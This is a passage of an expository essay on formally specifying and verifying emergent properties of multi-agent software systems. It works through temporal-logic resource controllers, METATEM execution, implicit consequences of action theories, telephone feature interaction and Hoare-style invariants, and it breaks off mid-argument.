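# Whether emergent properties of interacting software agents can be specified and verified as well as properties stated in logic

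## The question, the argument behind it and the terms it needs

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that sense their surroundings, choose their own actions and interact with one another. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) lists air traffic control, process control and fault diagnosis among the applications in which engineers have used agents. A failure in such applications can kill people or damage property, so the builders want to know beforehand what the group will and will not do. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, provides this knowledge through mathematical proof or exhaustive checking, and its methods start from an exact statement of the property to be verified.

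Designers build some agents from logical formulas. Others run on ordinary code, which may not state anywhere what the agents do as a group. An emergent property is a property of the whole group that arises from the agents' interaction and that no single agent's rules state. The question is whether emergent properties can be specified and verified as well as properties that a designer has written in logic.

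### One controller, written twice

Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, give a small example of an agent made of logic. It hands out a resource that never runs out but that only one agent may possess at any time. Many agents may ask for it at once. The whole controller consists of three rules:

- **Answering rule.** If an agent asks for the resource, the controller eventually gives it to that agent.
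- **Asking rule.** The controller does not give the resource to an agent that has not asked since it last received it.
- **Exclusion rule.** If the controller gives the resource to *x* and to *y* at the same moment, then *x* and *y* are the same agent.

In the original these are formulas of temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time, and an interpreter for the language Concurrent METATEM runs them as they stand. A programmer who had never met temporal logic would write a loop instead, perhaps like this one:

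```
waiting = an empty queue
repeat forever:
    for each request that has arrived:
        if the sender is not in waiting, add it at the back
    if waiting is not empty:
        remove the agent at the front
        give it the resource for this round
```

The logical version states the rule "never two holders at once" directly, as its exclusion rule. The loop has no such line. Two agents never hold the resource in the same round because the program contains a single "give" instruction, which runs at most once per round and serves one agent. The reader has to work this out from how the lines interact. If someone starts a second copy of the loop, with its own queue, to speed things up, two agents can hold the resource at once even though the program's text is unchanged.

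The answering rule is even harder to spot in the loop. It holds because a queue serves agents in the order they made their requests. If the programmer replaces the queue with a stack, which serves the newest request first, two agents that keep making requests can leave a third waiting forever.

### Agents, traces and properties

Wooldridge and Ciancarini require an agent to decide what to do without direct intervention by others, respond in time to changes around it, take the initiative in pursuit of its goals, and deal with other agents, for instance by negotiating. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) uses nearly the same list. The first requirement, independence of decision, causes difficulty later. In a language such as Java, when one part of a program calls a public method of another part, the method runs. An agent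 may refuse a request, so whoever wrote the request cannot tell from its text what will happen.

Agents also differ from the programs that the oldest specification methods were designed for. A compiler takes an input, produces an output and stops, so its designer can specify it with one condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold afterwards. The resource controller never stops, and Wooldridge and Ciancarini point out that a designer has to specify such a system by its ongoing behaviour.

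A *trace* is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. A *property* is a condition on the system's behaviour, in the simplest case a set of permitted traces. The exclusion rule, as a property, is the set of all traces in which no state contains grants to two different agents. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to that set. The loop and the logical controller can therefore have the same property, although only the logical controller contains a sentence that expresses it.

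A *specification* is an exact statement of the properties a system should have. *Verification* establishes that the system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification was the right one. The controller shows why both are necessary. Its exclusion rule covers grants made at the same moment, which is enough if each grant lasts for a single step. But if agents keep the resource for an hour, the controller can grant it to one agent at noon and to another a minute later. Two agents then hold the resource at once, even though the controller meets its specification. The controller would pass verification, so only validation could reveal the mistake.

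### Always, eventually, safety and liveness

Temporal logic needs two operators for most of what follows. The formula □*p*, "always *p*", is true at a moment of a trace if *p* holds at that moment and at every later one. The exclusion rule is an example. For any agents *x* and *y*:

□(give(*x*) ∧ give(*y*) → *x* = *y*)

The formula ◇*p*, "eventually *p*", is true if *p* holds at that moment or at some later one, so ◇give(*a*) means that agent *a* gets the resource sooner or later. Either operator can replace the other with the help of negation, since "always *p*" is the same as "never not-*p*", or ¬◇¬*p*. They also nest. The answering rule becomes

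□(ask(*x*) → ◇give(*x*))

which means that at every moment, if *x* asks, a grant to *x* lies ahead. Notation varies between authors. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, write G for "always" and F for "eventually", and keep the box and the diamond for necessity and possibility.

The exclusion rule is a *safety* property, meaning that something bad must never happen. If a system breaks the rule, it does so at a definite moment, and an observer who has watched the run up to that moment needs to see no more, because nothing later can undo the violation. The asking rule is also a safety property, since an unrequested grant is visible as soon as it occurs. The answering rule is a *liveness* property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No observer can detect a violation of this rule in a finite time, because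 however long an agent has waited, the grant might still come at the next step.

A specification usually needs both families, since either is easy to satisfy without the other. A controller can be safe by never granting anything to anyone, or keep nobody waiting by granting everything to everyone at once.

Two verification methods recur throughout the subject. In theorem proving, the verifier uses the program's text to derive a logical theory of how the program behaves, then proves that the specification follows from that theory. In model checking, a tool examines every reachable state or run of a model of the program to see whether the formula holds. According to Mascardi and colleagues, theorem proving is possible if someone can give the programming language a set of axioms, and model checking remains an option otherwise.

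### Two uses of logic

People who contrast agents built from logic with agents built from code often conflate two uses of logic, which Singh, Rao and Georgeff separate. Logic can be an internal language, in which the agent itself reasons or acts while it runs, or an external language, in which a designer describes the agent, plans it and verifies its behaviour. Only the internal use requires an agent that can reason explicitly, so a designer can use logic to describe and verify an agent that is just a plain loop.

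Singh, Rao and Georgeff think it is generally infeasible for one language to serve both purposes, though that would be ideal. An agent in a changing environment has to reach its conclusions quickly, which favours a small language whose inference takes little computation, but a designer who has to describe everything that a group of independent agents might do is better served by a rich one. Languages that agents can execute directly therefore tend to be cut-down versions of those that designers use to describe agents.

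Wooldridge and Ciancarini give an example that shows the external use and a difficulty with it. The designer of a process control system might require that if one agent believes valve 32 is open, it should intend that another agent believe this too. The requirement doesn't specify how the first agent passes on the news, which is a merit in a specification. But checking a program against the requirement means determining what the agent believes, and Wooldridge and Ciancarini know of no general way to do that for a program written in, say, Pascal. The resource controller doesn't have this problem because asking and giving can be observed from outside.

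The controller in Concurrent METATEM combines the two uses, which makes it an appealing example but also a confusing one. Its formulas are the program and also describe what the program should do. Even in this language the two roles can be separated. Luck and d'Inverno note in *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems* that a designer can execute such a description directly, refine it into a more detailed one, or verify it against a logical requirement, and in the last case the requirement is a further formula, separate from the agent. In the same way, a designer can write down the exclusion rule separately and ask whether the loop obeys it. Whether the agent is made of logic is therefore a different question from whether somebody has stated the property in logic.

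### The argument

The case for treating emergent properties as second best has three steps, reconstructed here from worries that recur in the literature on agent-oriented software engineering.

1. When a designer states a property as an axiom, that is, as a logical formula that is part of the agent's definition and that its behaviour must satisfy, anyone can examine the property apart from the rest of the agent.
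2. When a property emerges from conventional code, nobody has written it anywhere, so nobody can isolate it.
3. What nobody can isolate, nobody can specify and verify as well as a property that stands by itself.

It follows that emergent properties of agents in conventional code are open to worse specification and worse verification than properties stated as axioms.

The first premise relies on advantages of formal language that even its critics accept. *The insufficiency of formal design methods* describes two advantages of a formal specification as undisputed. It is unambiguous, and people can manipulate it by its syntax alone, as in a formal proof. The paper also describes a basic difficulty in relating the specification to executable code, but that difficulty seems to disappear for an agent whose formulas are its code.

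The loop is too simple to illustrate the second premise well, because it is a single program of seven lines and a patient reader can recover the exclusion rule from it. A factory that Jennings describes is a better example. The standard way to run such a plant is to draw up a central schedule, typically for one day, that fixes which part goes to which machine and when. Machines break down and operations overrun, so the plant rarely keeps to the schedule. Several organisations have therefore given each part and each machine its own agent. A part's agent tries to get the part to the end of the line with all the required operations done, a machine's agent tries to maximise throughput, and the two negotiate over every operation. Jennings credits these systems with higher throughput and better resistance to failure. But an engineer could read the central schedule beforehand and check whether two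 parts were booked on one machine at the same time. With agents, the full schedule exists only at the end of the day. An engineer who wants to be sure that parts never end up waiting for one another in a circle has no schedule to check in advance, and no agent's code refers to such circles.

The comparison depends on the third premise, which implies that emergent properties are harder to verify well, but not impossible to verify. The argument can be challenged on two grounds. Stated axioms may be less separable than they look, and emergent properties may be easier to specify precisely than they appear in the factory example.

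### Where the worry comes from

Jennings spends most of his paper arguing that agents suit complex, distributed software and will enter the mainstream of software engineering. He discusses the drawbacks in one section and names two that he considers inherent in the approach.

One is that the patterns and outcomes of interaction are "inherently unpredictable". Agents decide at run time which of their goals require help from others, whom to ask and when. Each decision depends on the agent's internal state, its perceptions and its standing relative to the other agents. The agent it asks may grant the request, refuse it or bargain over it. Luck and d'Inverno go further and treat the uncertainty as part of what autonomy means. In their view, no agent can know in advance exactly what its own actions or those of others will bring about.

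The other drawback is emergent behaviour. Jennings writes that when processes run side by side and interact, they produce phenomena that cannot be reduced to the behaviour of the individual components alone. Predicting the whole from its parts is then extremely difficult and "sometimes impossible". He does not always count this as a fault, because emergence may make a simulation of a market or a society more accurate. It becomes a fault when the builders need to know what the system will do.

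Wooldridge and Ciancarini have similar concerns about size and openness. They expect systems with massive numbers of interacting agents to be prone to feedback and to unstable or chaotic behaviour. They also think it is hard to know even how to write a specification for an open system, where components arrive that nobody could foresee at design time.

None of these authors makes the whole argument. Jennings writes about predicting behaviour, and a property that is hard to predict from the parts might still be easy to state. He also reports that designers of particular systems avoid both drawbacks by using interaction protocols whose properties they can analyse formally, fixing the organisation of the agents in advance, or limiting how much the agents may interact. He says each of these restrictions takes away some of the power that made agents attractive.

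## Properties written as axioms, and how far they can be examined one at a time

The first premise is that anyone can examine an axiom apart from the rest of the agent. This is most likely to hold when the agent consists only of axioms, because no conventional code then comes between what the designer wrote and what the agent does. Michael Fisher developed Concurrent METATEM, the language of the logical resource controller, for agents of this kind. *METATEM* (Fisher, 2006) reviews about fifteen years of work on the language and explains how its programs run.

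### How a set of axioms runs

An agent in this language has an interface, which lists the messages it can receive and send, and a set of rules of the form "if this held in the past, do that now or later". Mascardi and colleagues report that a designer can always rewrite formulas of the underlying temporal logic into this form, so this form does not limit what the language can express.

The interface also determines what the controller can make true. The controller can make give(*a*) true, which is the same act as broadcasting the grant to the other agents, but ask(*a*) becomes true only when a message from agent *a* arrives.

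To execute a set of rules is to build a trace in which all of them are true. The interpreter first reduces the rules to three kinds:

- An initial rule limits what can be true at the first moment.
- A step rule has the form "if this holds now, that holds at the next moment".
- A sometime rule has the form "if this holds now, that holds at some later moment". It creates a promise, which Fisher calls an eventuality.

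The interpreter then builds the trace one state at a time:

1. It works out from the initial rules which first states are possible, and picks one.
2. It checks which sometime rules apply in that state and adds their promises to the end of a list.
3. It works out from the step rules which next states are possible and picks one, trying to keep the oldest promises first. Anything that no rule requires to be true, it leaves false.
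4. It strikes the kept promises off the list and carries on from step 2 with the new state.
5. If it finds no possible next state, or if a promise has waited too long, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries a different one.

Suppose agents *a* and *b* ask for the resource at moment 1 and agent *c* asks at moment 2. The controller acts on a request from the next moment on, and the run looks like this:

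| Moment | Requests | Grant | Promises still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b* | none | *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *c* | *a* | *b*, *c* |
| 3 | none | *b* | *c* |
| 4 | none | *c* | none |
| 5 | none | none | none |

At moment 2 the interpreter tries to keep both promises it made at moment 1. But once give(*a*) is true, the exclusion rule makes give(*b*) impossible, so the promise to *b* stays on the list.

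Fisher reports a theorem that if the interpreter always tries the oldest promises first, it builds a trace exactly when the rules are satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes all of them true. "Too long" here means 2⁵ⁿ states, where *n* is the number of rules, after which the interpreter gives up on a promise. Giving up is safe because a satisfiable set of rules in this logic always has a trace built from a finite set of states, and the limit is high enough for the interpreter to try them all.

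### What the designer gains

Verifying such an agent means proving that its specification implies a given property. Fisher, Dennis and Hepple, in *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, write this as ⊢ SPEC ⇒ φ, where SPEC is the conjunction of the agent's axioms, φ is the property and ⊢ means "it is provable that".

The exclusion rule can be proved from SPEC in one line, because SPEC is the conjunction of the answering rule, the asking rule and the exclusion rule, and a conjunction implies each of its parts. Proving the same property for the loop required an argument about how the lines of the program interact.

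Other properties take slightly more work. Suppose the designer wants to know that every agent that asks will at some moment hold the resource while a given other agent does not:

□(ask(*a*) → ◇(give(*a*) ∧ ¬give(*b*))), for different agents *a* and *b*

If *a* asks, the answering rule guarantees that give(*a*) is true at some moment. If give(*b*) were also true then, the exclusion rule would make *a* and *b* the same agent, but they are different agents. So give(*b*) is false at that moment, and the property follows. Fisher's *Implementing Temporal Logics* surveys theorem provers, such as TRP++, that search for proofs in temporal logic automatically.

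Axioms are also easy to add and remove. A new axiom can only remove traces from the permitted set, so anything true of every trace before is still true of every trace that remains, and the designer's existing proofs stay valid. Deleting an axiom invalidates only the proofs that used it. Changes to conventional code come with no such assurance. For example, replacing the queue in the loop with a stack changes only one data structure, but it removes the guarantee that every request gets an answer.

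A change can also be limited to one rule. If the owner buys a second copy of the resource, the designer replaces the exclusion rule with "of any three agents that receive a grant at the same moment, at least two are the same agent" and leaves the other two rules alone. Fisher, Dennis and Hepple point out that if a refined, more detailed specification implies the original one, it also implies everything the original implied.

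These benefits also appear in a larger example. Fisher describes a model of railway signalling in which a station must eventually permit each train that requests entry, and may permit at most one train at a time. These rules have the same form as the controller's answering and exclusion rules. An inspector can check whether the model ever allows two trains into a station together by finding and reading the relevant line.

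In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that logical agents have clean semantics, that people can read and verify them, and that a logical proof converts easily into an explanation in ordinary language. However, Mascardi and colleagues surveyed six executable logic languages in 2003 and found that most such languages were very inefficient and scaled badly. They considered them suitable only for simple prototypes. This seriously limits where the premise applies, but doesn't affect whether it is true.

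### What the interpreter adds

Even in the favourable case, some of the agent's behaviour comes from the interpreter rather than the axioms. In the run above, the controller served *a*, *b* and *c* in a sensible order, but no axiom specifies one. The order came from the interpreter's list of promises, which has the same function as the queue in the loop.

Fisher describes an extension of the language that lets an agent reorder this list by what it considers important or achievable. The theorem about building traces then also requires the reordering to be fair. With an unfair ordering, such as newest first, old promises could wait indefinitely behind a stream of new ones. The stack caused the same fault in the loop, and here it would appear without any change to an axiom.

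If the designer deletes the asking rule, the remaining axioms allow the controller to give the resource to agents that never asked. In practice the controller will not do so, because the interpreter treats everything as false unless a rule requires it to be true. A tester comparing the program before and after the deletion would therefore see no difference, though one might appear if someone later moved the axioms to an interpreter with different defaults.

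In a football example from Fisher's review, an attacker with the ball can shoot or pass, and has a slight built-in preference for shooting. If it has time to reason about what its team-mates believe, and about what they believe about each other, it works out that passing is better. Near the end of the game, the programmers limit how deeply the agent can nest such beliefs, so it shoots. Fisher stresses that the program rules are the same in both cases.

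An axiom is true of every trace that the interpreter completes, but it doesn't specify which of the permitted traces will occur.

### A consequence nobody wrote

A more serious problem for the premise arises inside the axioms. Suppose some agents complain that they lose the resource too soon, and the designer adds a keeping rule, by which a grant, once given, lasts for ever:

□(give(*x*) → □give(*x*))

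The rule is short and clear, and it is reasonable for a resource such as a permanent telephone number. Suppose two different agents, *a* and *b*, both ask, possibly at different times.

1. By the answering rule, there is a moment *m* at which give(*a*) is true and a moment *n* at which give(*b*) is true.
2. By the keeping rule, give(*a*) is true at every moment from *m* on, and give(*b*) at every moment from *n* on.
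3. At the later of the two moments, both are therefore true.
4. By the exclusion rule, *a* and *b* are the same agent, which contradicts the assumption.

Hence two different agents can never both ask, even at different times. If *a* asks today, *b* cannot ask in ten years' time. No single axiom restricts who may ask, and the controller has no power over what other agents ask for, yet this restriction follows logically from the controller's axioms taken together.

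The problem arises only when all three rules are combined, so examining them singly or in pairs does not reveal it. The answering and exclusion rules are compatible with any pattern of requests from a fixed group of agents, because the controller can serve the agents in turn. The answering and keeping rules are also compatible with any pattern, because without the exclusion rule all the agents can hold the resource together. So are the exclusion and keeping rules, because the controller can refuse every request.

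The asking rule allows a grant only to an agent that has asked since its last grant, and under the keeping rule every moment of possession counts as a new grant. The one agent allowed to ask must therefore ask again at every moment forever. This happens because "give" now stands both for handing over the resource and for having it. A designer could remove the need for repeated requests by introducing a separate statement, hold(*x*), but the ban on a second agent's request would remain.

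A consistency check will not find the mistake. Fisher, Dennis and Hepple require a specification to be satisfiable, and this one is, because all its rules hold in a trace where only *a* asks, and it repeats its request at every moment.

### What happens when the second agent asks

The mistake shows up only in a run. For two agents, and leaving the asking rule aside, the interpreter works with six rules:

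```
start    =>  not give(a) or not give(b)
true     =>  next (not give(a) or not give(b))
ask(a)   =>  sometime give(a)
ask(b)   =>  sometime give(b)
give(a)  =>  next give(a)
give(b)  =>  next give(b)
```

Agent *a* requests the resource and gets it. Later *b* requests it, and the interpreter adds the promise to *b* to its list. At every later moment it tries to make give(*b*) true and fails, because the keeping rule forces give(*a*) to be true and the exclusion rule forbids both. No single state looks wrong. With six rules, the interpreter concludes that the promise has been pending too long after 2³⁰ (more than a billion) states, which takes about twelve days at a thousand states per second.

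The controller then has to go back to an earlier choice, most obviously the grant to *a*, but *a* has already received the message. Fisher notes that an agent cannot backtrack past a broadcast, and that this makes the semantics of communicating agents much more complex. Undoing the grant wouldn't help anyway, since the controller would owe the resource to both *a* and *b* for ever, whichever it served first.

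When requests come from outside, the rules can be satisfiable even though the agent has no way to satisfy them. The theorem about building traces doesn't rule this out, because it covers an interpreter that chooses the whole of each state, and such an interpreter would choose states in which *b* never asks.

Fisher, Dennis and Hepple recognise the difficulty when they compare direct execution with synthesis, in which a tool derives an ordinary program from the specification. They liken direct execution to interpreting a program and synthesis to compiling one. A synthesised program is guaranteed to work in every situation, whereas an executable specification may reach states that it cannot satisfy, although researchers have put much work into rules of thumb for avoiding them. For the four-rule controller, a synthesis tool would have to report at design time that no suitable program exists,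 but direct execution would start normally and fail when a second customer arrived. However, execution is much quicker than synthesis, and it often works for logics in which nobody can synthesise programs automatically.

Published examples also have unstated consequences. Mascardi and colleagues program the same orange seller, with a minimum price of 1 euro and a maximum of 2, in each of their six languages. In the Concurrent METATEM version, the seller accepts an offer of 2 euros or more and ships the oranges if it has enough. It refuses an offer of 1 euro or less. For any offer in between, it proposes the midpoint between that offer and 2 euros. An offer of 1.50 brings a counter-offer of 1.75, and a buyer who then offers 1.75 gets another counter-offer, of 1.875.

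The buyer cannot close the deal by accepting either, because the seller's interface lists only one kind of incoming message, a new proposal. Only the rule for acceptable offers leads to a shipment, so the seller never ships an orange for less than 2 euros. Its minimum price determines whether it haggles or refuses, but does not affect any sale. Mascardi and colleagues wanted a simple example for comparing languages, and the gap hardly matters for that purpose. Still, each rule is readable and looks sensible alone, and no single rule shows that the seller will never sell for less than 2 euros.

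### The immortal turkey

Andreas Herzig and Ivan Varzinczak have made this objection in general form. In *Domain descriptions should be modular* (2004), they argued that a good set of axioms must do more than avoid contradiction, and in *Metatheory of actions* (2018), they developed the idea with proofs and algorithms.

They study action theories, which are sets of formulas that describe what actions do and when somebody can perform them. In their notation, [*a*]φ means that φ is true after every possible execution of action *a*. If an action has no possible execution in some state, then anything at all is true "after every execution", including a contradiction, so [*a*]⊥ is a way of writing that *a* is impossible there. The formula ⟨*a*⟩⊤ means that *a* is possible. An action theory contains four kinds of law, which they illustrate with a turkey and a gun:

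- A static law mentions no action and limits which states can exist. If the turkey is walking, it is alive: walking → alive.
- An effect law gives the result of an action. Teasing the turkey makes it walk: [tease]walking.
- An executability law gives conditions under which an action is possible. It is always possible to tease the turkey: ⟨tease⟩⊤.
- An inexecutability law gives conditions under which an action is impossible. Nobody can tease a dead turkey: ¬alive → [tease]⊥.

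Each law looks harmless on its own. Under the inexecutability law, nobody can tease a dead turkey. Under the executability law, somebody can tease the turkey in every state. Together they rule out any state in which the turkey is dead, so the theory entails "alive", even after the gun is fired. Herzig and Varzinczak call such a formula an implicit static law. It mentions no action and follows from the theory as a whole, but not from the static laws alone.

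Removing the law that nobody can tease a dead turkey does not fix the theory, because the other laws imply it. Teasing makes the turkey walk, and a walking turkey is alive, so the turkey is alive after any teasing. The theory also specifies which actions can change which facts, and teasing is not among the actions that can bring a turkey to life. A turkey that is alive after teasing must therefore have been alive before. So nobody can tease a dead turkey, and the turkey's immortality still follows.

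To prevent this, Herzig and Varzinczak keep the kinds of law in separate modules. Static laws may affect what follows about actions, but laws about actions must not produce new static laws. *Action Theory Evolution* (2008) defines a theory as modular if every formula without actions that follows from the whole theory already follows from its static laws. The paper gives another failure, a description of a coffee machine that implies the customer always has a token, although no static law requires this. According to the paper, a modular theory can be tested for consistency by checking only its static laws, which are formulas of ordinary propositional logic.

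Herzig and Varzinczak give an algorithm that finds the implicit static laws. For every law of the form "action *a* is possible when φ", it combines the effect and inexecutability laws for *a* in all possible ways to derive conditions under which *a* would be impossible. If the static laws allow φ and such a condition to be true together, there is a conflict, and the algorithm adds an implicit static law that rules out the combination. It repeats this process with the enlarged set of static laws until it finds no new ones. Herzig and Varzinczak prove that the algorithm always stops, and that it returns nothing if and only if the theory has no implicit static laws.

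An action with *n* effect and inexecutability laws has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to examine, which is 1,023 for ten laws and more than a million for twenty. Deriving the consequences of each combination can itself take exponential effort. Herzig and Varzinczak expect the number of laws per action to be small in practice but admit that the size of the derived formulas is harder to control.

The algorithm also cannot determine what to do with its findings. In the turkey's case, the sensible repair is to weaken the executability law to "it is possible to tease the turkey if it is alive". In another example, an agent moves along a line of whole numbers, and the algorithm finds the implicit law that the agent cannot be at two numbers at once. That law is true, and the designer had merely forgotten to write it down. The two findings have the same logical form, so a person has to judge which is an error.

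Herzig and Varzinczak acknowledge the objection that nobody would make such silly mistakes, and answer that their examples are simple on purpose. They argue that in applications of real interest, one cannot rely on the designer to know all the side effects of the formulas. The resource controller supports their argument, because its bad consequence follows only from three rules together, and anyone asked to check only the new keeping rule would have approved it.

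Their idea applies to the controller with a small change. The controller does not determine which requests are made, so a good set of axioms for it should entail nothing about requests alone. The four rules fail this test, but the loop from the previous section, which is conventional code, shows that the original three pass. For any pattern of requests from a fixed group of agents, the loop produces a trace in which the answering, asking and exclusion rules are all true, so those rules do not rule out any such pattern.

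*On Action Theory Change* (2014) lists work on notions of modularity, similar to the one for action theories, in sets of regulations, ontologies (formal vocabularies of a subject), and several other logics of action.

### Telephone features

Engineers who work on telephone software have long dealt with the same problem, which they call feature interaction. A feature is an optional service added to the basic call. Call waiting sounds a tone when someone rings a subscriber who is already on the telephone. Call forwarding on busy sends such a call to another number. Each feature works on its own and can be described in one sentence. If a subscriber buys both, they conflict, because a call to the busy line requires the exchange both to sound the tone and to send the call elsewhere.

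When written as axioms, the two features behave like the rules of the controller. Together with the basic rule that the exchange treats each call in only one of the ways the features require, they imply that nobody ever rings the subscriber while the line is busy. The axioms are consistent by themselves, but adding the fact that somebody rings while the line is busy produces a contradiction.

Another well-known case involves call screening. Alice's line blocks calls to Charles, but Bob forwards his calls to Charles, so Alice reaches Charles when she rings Bob. Whether logic can detect the conflict depends on how the designer phrased the screening rule. If the rule is "no call from Alice's line ever reaches Charles", the axioms imply that Alice never rings Bob while his forwarding is on, and a tool that searches for unwanted consequences can find this. If the rule is "the exchange rejects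 any call in which Alice dials Charles's number", there is no logical conflict. The system meets its specification even though Alice reaches Charles, and only validation can show that the rule did not express what the person who ordered the screening wanted.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the controller shows that checking the pairs is not always enough. The companies and teams that add features over the years also may not know one another's work. Even if each of them stated its own feature exactly in logic, the exchange would still do things that none of them had stated.

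### The price of knowing what follows

The effort of reading an axiom grows with its length, but the effort of finding out whether another formula follows from it depends on the logic. For the logics that agent designers like best, that effort can be unlimited.

Propositional temporal logic is the mildest case. It has "always", "eventually" and "next", but it cannot express a rule about all agents at once, so a designer has to write separate rules for each named agent. For a hundred agents, the exclusion rule becomes 4,950 rules, one for each pair. The logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always eventually determine whether a formula follows. Fisher classifies this problem as PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only moderately with the length of the formulas, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

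First-order logic adds "for all *x*" and "there is an *x*", which lets the designer write the exclusion rule once for any number of agents. Even without operators for time, this logic is only semi-decidable. If a formula follows from the axioms, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but otherwise the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can avoid this in all cases, so a designer whose theorem prover has run for a week cannot tell whether the proof is long or does not exist.

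When a logic has both quantifiers and time, even the one-sided guarantee disappears. Fisher points out that the valid formulas of first-order temporal logic are not recursively enumerable, so no procedure can list them all, and any proof system the designer chooses will leave some true consequences without a proof. The full language of Concurrent METATEM allows such formulas, including the controller's rules, which apply to any *x* and *y*. Fisher considered restricting the language to a part of the logic with better properties, but found the known options quite restrictive. He therefore treats execution of the full language as an attempt to build a trace, which may fail even when one exists.

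Agent designers often want to combine statements about time with statements about belief, ability or probability. Fisher, Dennis and Hepple give the example of a formula which means, roughly, that if an agent believes something will eventually happen and can bring it about at the next moment, then it will happen with a probability of 70 per cent. The formula is easy to read, but reasoning with such combinations can be very hard, and some simpler ones are already undecidable. An important case combines time with common knowledge, where everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the group has at least two members and they never forget anything, no algorithm can decide which formulas of the combined logic are valid, even though the logics of time and common knowledge are each decidable on their own. Roughly, this is because moments of time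 form one direction of a grid and chains of "she considers it possible that he considers it possible" form the other, and a formula about a grid can describe the computation of any computer.

These results concern the worst case. Many useful specifications are easy, and a person can often guide a theorem prover to a proof it would not have found alone. Costantini notes that theorem proving for agents often requires such help. The results show that writing an agent in logic doesn't remove the difficulty of verifying it, but they don't show that conventional code is easier to verify, since Rice's theorem sets a general limit there too.

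Theorem provers also have a limit that better algorithms would not remove. A prover determines whether φ follows, but somebody has to supply φ. Costantini observes that verification examines only the behaviours that a designer has explicitly picked out. The designer of the keeping rule could have used a prover to find out immediately whether two agents can ever both ask, but someone who thinks to check this has already partly recognised the problem. Herzig and Varzinczak's algorithm is valuable because it looks for every unwanted consequence of one particular kind, without the designer having to guess any of them.

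### What is left of the premise

Axioms can be examined one at a time as sentences. A designer can point to the exclusion rule, prove in one line that the specification implies it, and change it without changing the others. For safety properties, this gives a strong guarantee. If the other axioms conflict with the exclusion rule, the interpreter may get stuck or keep an agent waiting, but it does not produce a state in which two agents hold the resource. The controller with the keeping rule serves *b* very badly, but it never gives the resource to two agents at once.

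The premise is false for properties that result from axioms acting together. "At most one agent ever asks" is a property of the four-rule controller, but it is not written anywhere. Conventional code is criticized in the second premise for the same reason. Some properties of an agent built from logic are written in its text, but many more only follow from that text, and these can be as hard to find as any property of a program of loops and queues.

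The part of the premise that still holds may not require an agent written in logic. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) traces executing temporal formulas back to METATEM and an earlier language, Tempura, and describes how modern run-time verification tools build on them. These tools run formulas alongside a program and check them against its trace. The formulas are as easy to read, remove and replace as the controller's axioms, and the monitored program can be written in any language.

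## Isolating a property in conventional code

The second premise is that nobody can isolate a property of conventional code unless someone has written it down. But it could be possible to isolate a property that nobody has written down. A single program is the best place to test the premise, because interaction between agents adds further difficulties.

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare contradicts the premise by arguing that all the properties of a program, and all the consequences of running it, can in principle be found from its text by deduction alone. On this view, a property not stated in any line still follows from the text, much as a theorem follows from the axioms of geometry. Hoare makes the comparison with geometry himself in *Retrospective* (2009), where he recalls hoping to find axioms for a programming language like those Euclid had introduced for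 measuring land.

### Logical meaning for ordinary instructions

Hoare's basic notation is the triple *P* {*Q*} *R*, in which *Q* is a piece of program and *P* and *R* are logical formulas. It means that if the precondition *P* is true before *Q* starts, and *Q* finishes, then the postcondition *R* is true afterwards. A few rules determine which triples are true:

- **Assignment.** Whatever should be true of *x* after the instruction *x* := *f* must be true of *f* before it. To have *x* < 10 after *x* := *x* + 1, one needs *x* + 1 < 10 beforehand.
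- **Composition.** If the postcondition of one piece of program is the precondition of the next, the two triples join into one.
- **Consequence.** A triple remains true if someone replaces its precondition by a stronger formula or its postcondition by a weaker one.
- **Iteration.** Suppose that *P* is still true after one pass through the body of a loop whenever *P* and the loop's condition were true before it. Then if *P* is true when the loop starts, it is true when the loop ends, however many passes there were, and the loop's condition is then false.

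A formula such as *P* in the iteration rule is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Hoare's example is a program that divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y <= r:
    r := r - y
    q := 1 + q
```

If *x* is 17 and *y* is 5, the variables take these values:

| Passes completed | *r* | *q* | *r* + 5*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
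| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes, whatever the inputs. Each pass subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*, so *r* + *y* × *q* stays equal to *x*. When the loop ends, its condition is false, so *r* is smaller than *y*. Therefore *q* is the quotient and *r* the remainder. The equation *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* does not appear in the program, but Hoare isolates it and proves it in twelve formal lines, which he calls "excessively tedious".

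Hoare points out that the proof does not show that the program terminates, and his rules give no way to prove this for any program. If *y* is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, but the triple is still true because it only concerns runs that finish.

Hoare credits the core of the method to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, goes back further, to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing discussed how to check a large routine.

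### The controller with a holder and a queue

The earlier loop for the resource controller handed out the resource for one round at a time. In the following version, an agent keeps the resource until it gives it back:

```
holder = nobody
waiting = an empty queue
repeat forever:
    wait for the next message, from some agent x
    if it is a request and x is not in waiting:
        add x at the back of waiting
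    if it is a release and x = holder:
        holder = nobody
    if holder = nobody and waiting is not empty:
        holder = the agent at the front of waiting
        remove that agent from waiting
        send a grant to holder
```

An agent *has* the resource from the moment the controller sends it a grant until the controller receives its release. The program keeps no list of the agents that have the resource, so the verifier defines one that exists only in the proof, then tries to show that it never contains more than one agent.

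This loop never ends, so Hoare's iteration rule gives no useful postcondition. The invariant matters instead, because it is true after every pass.

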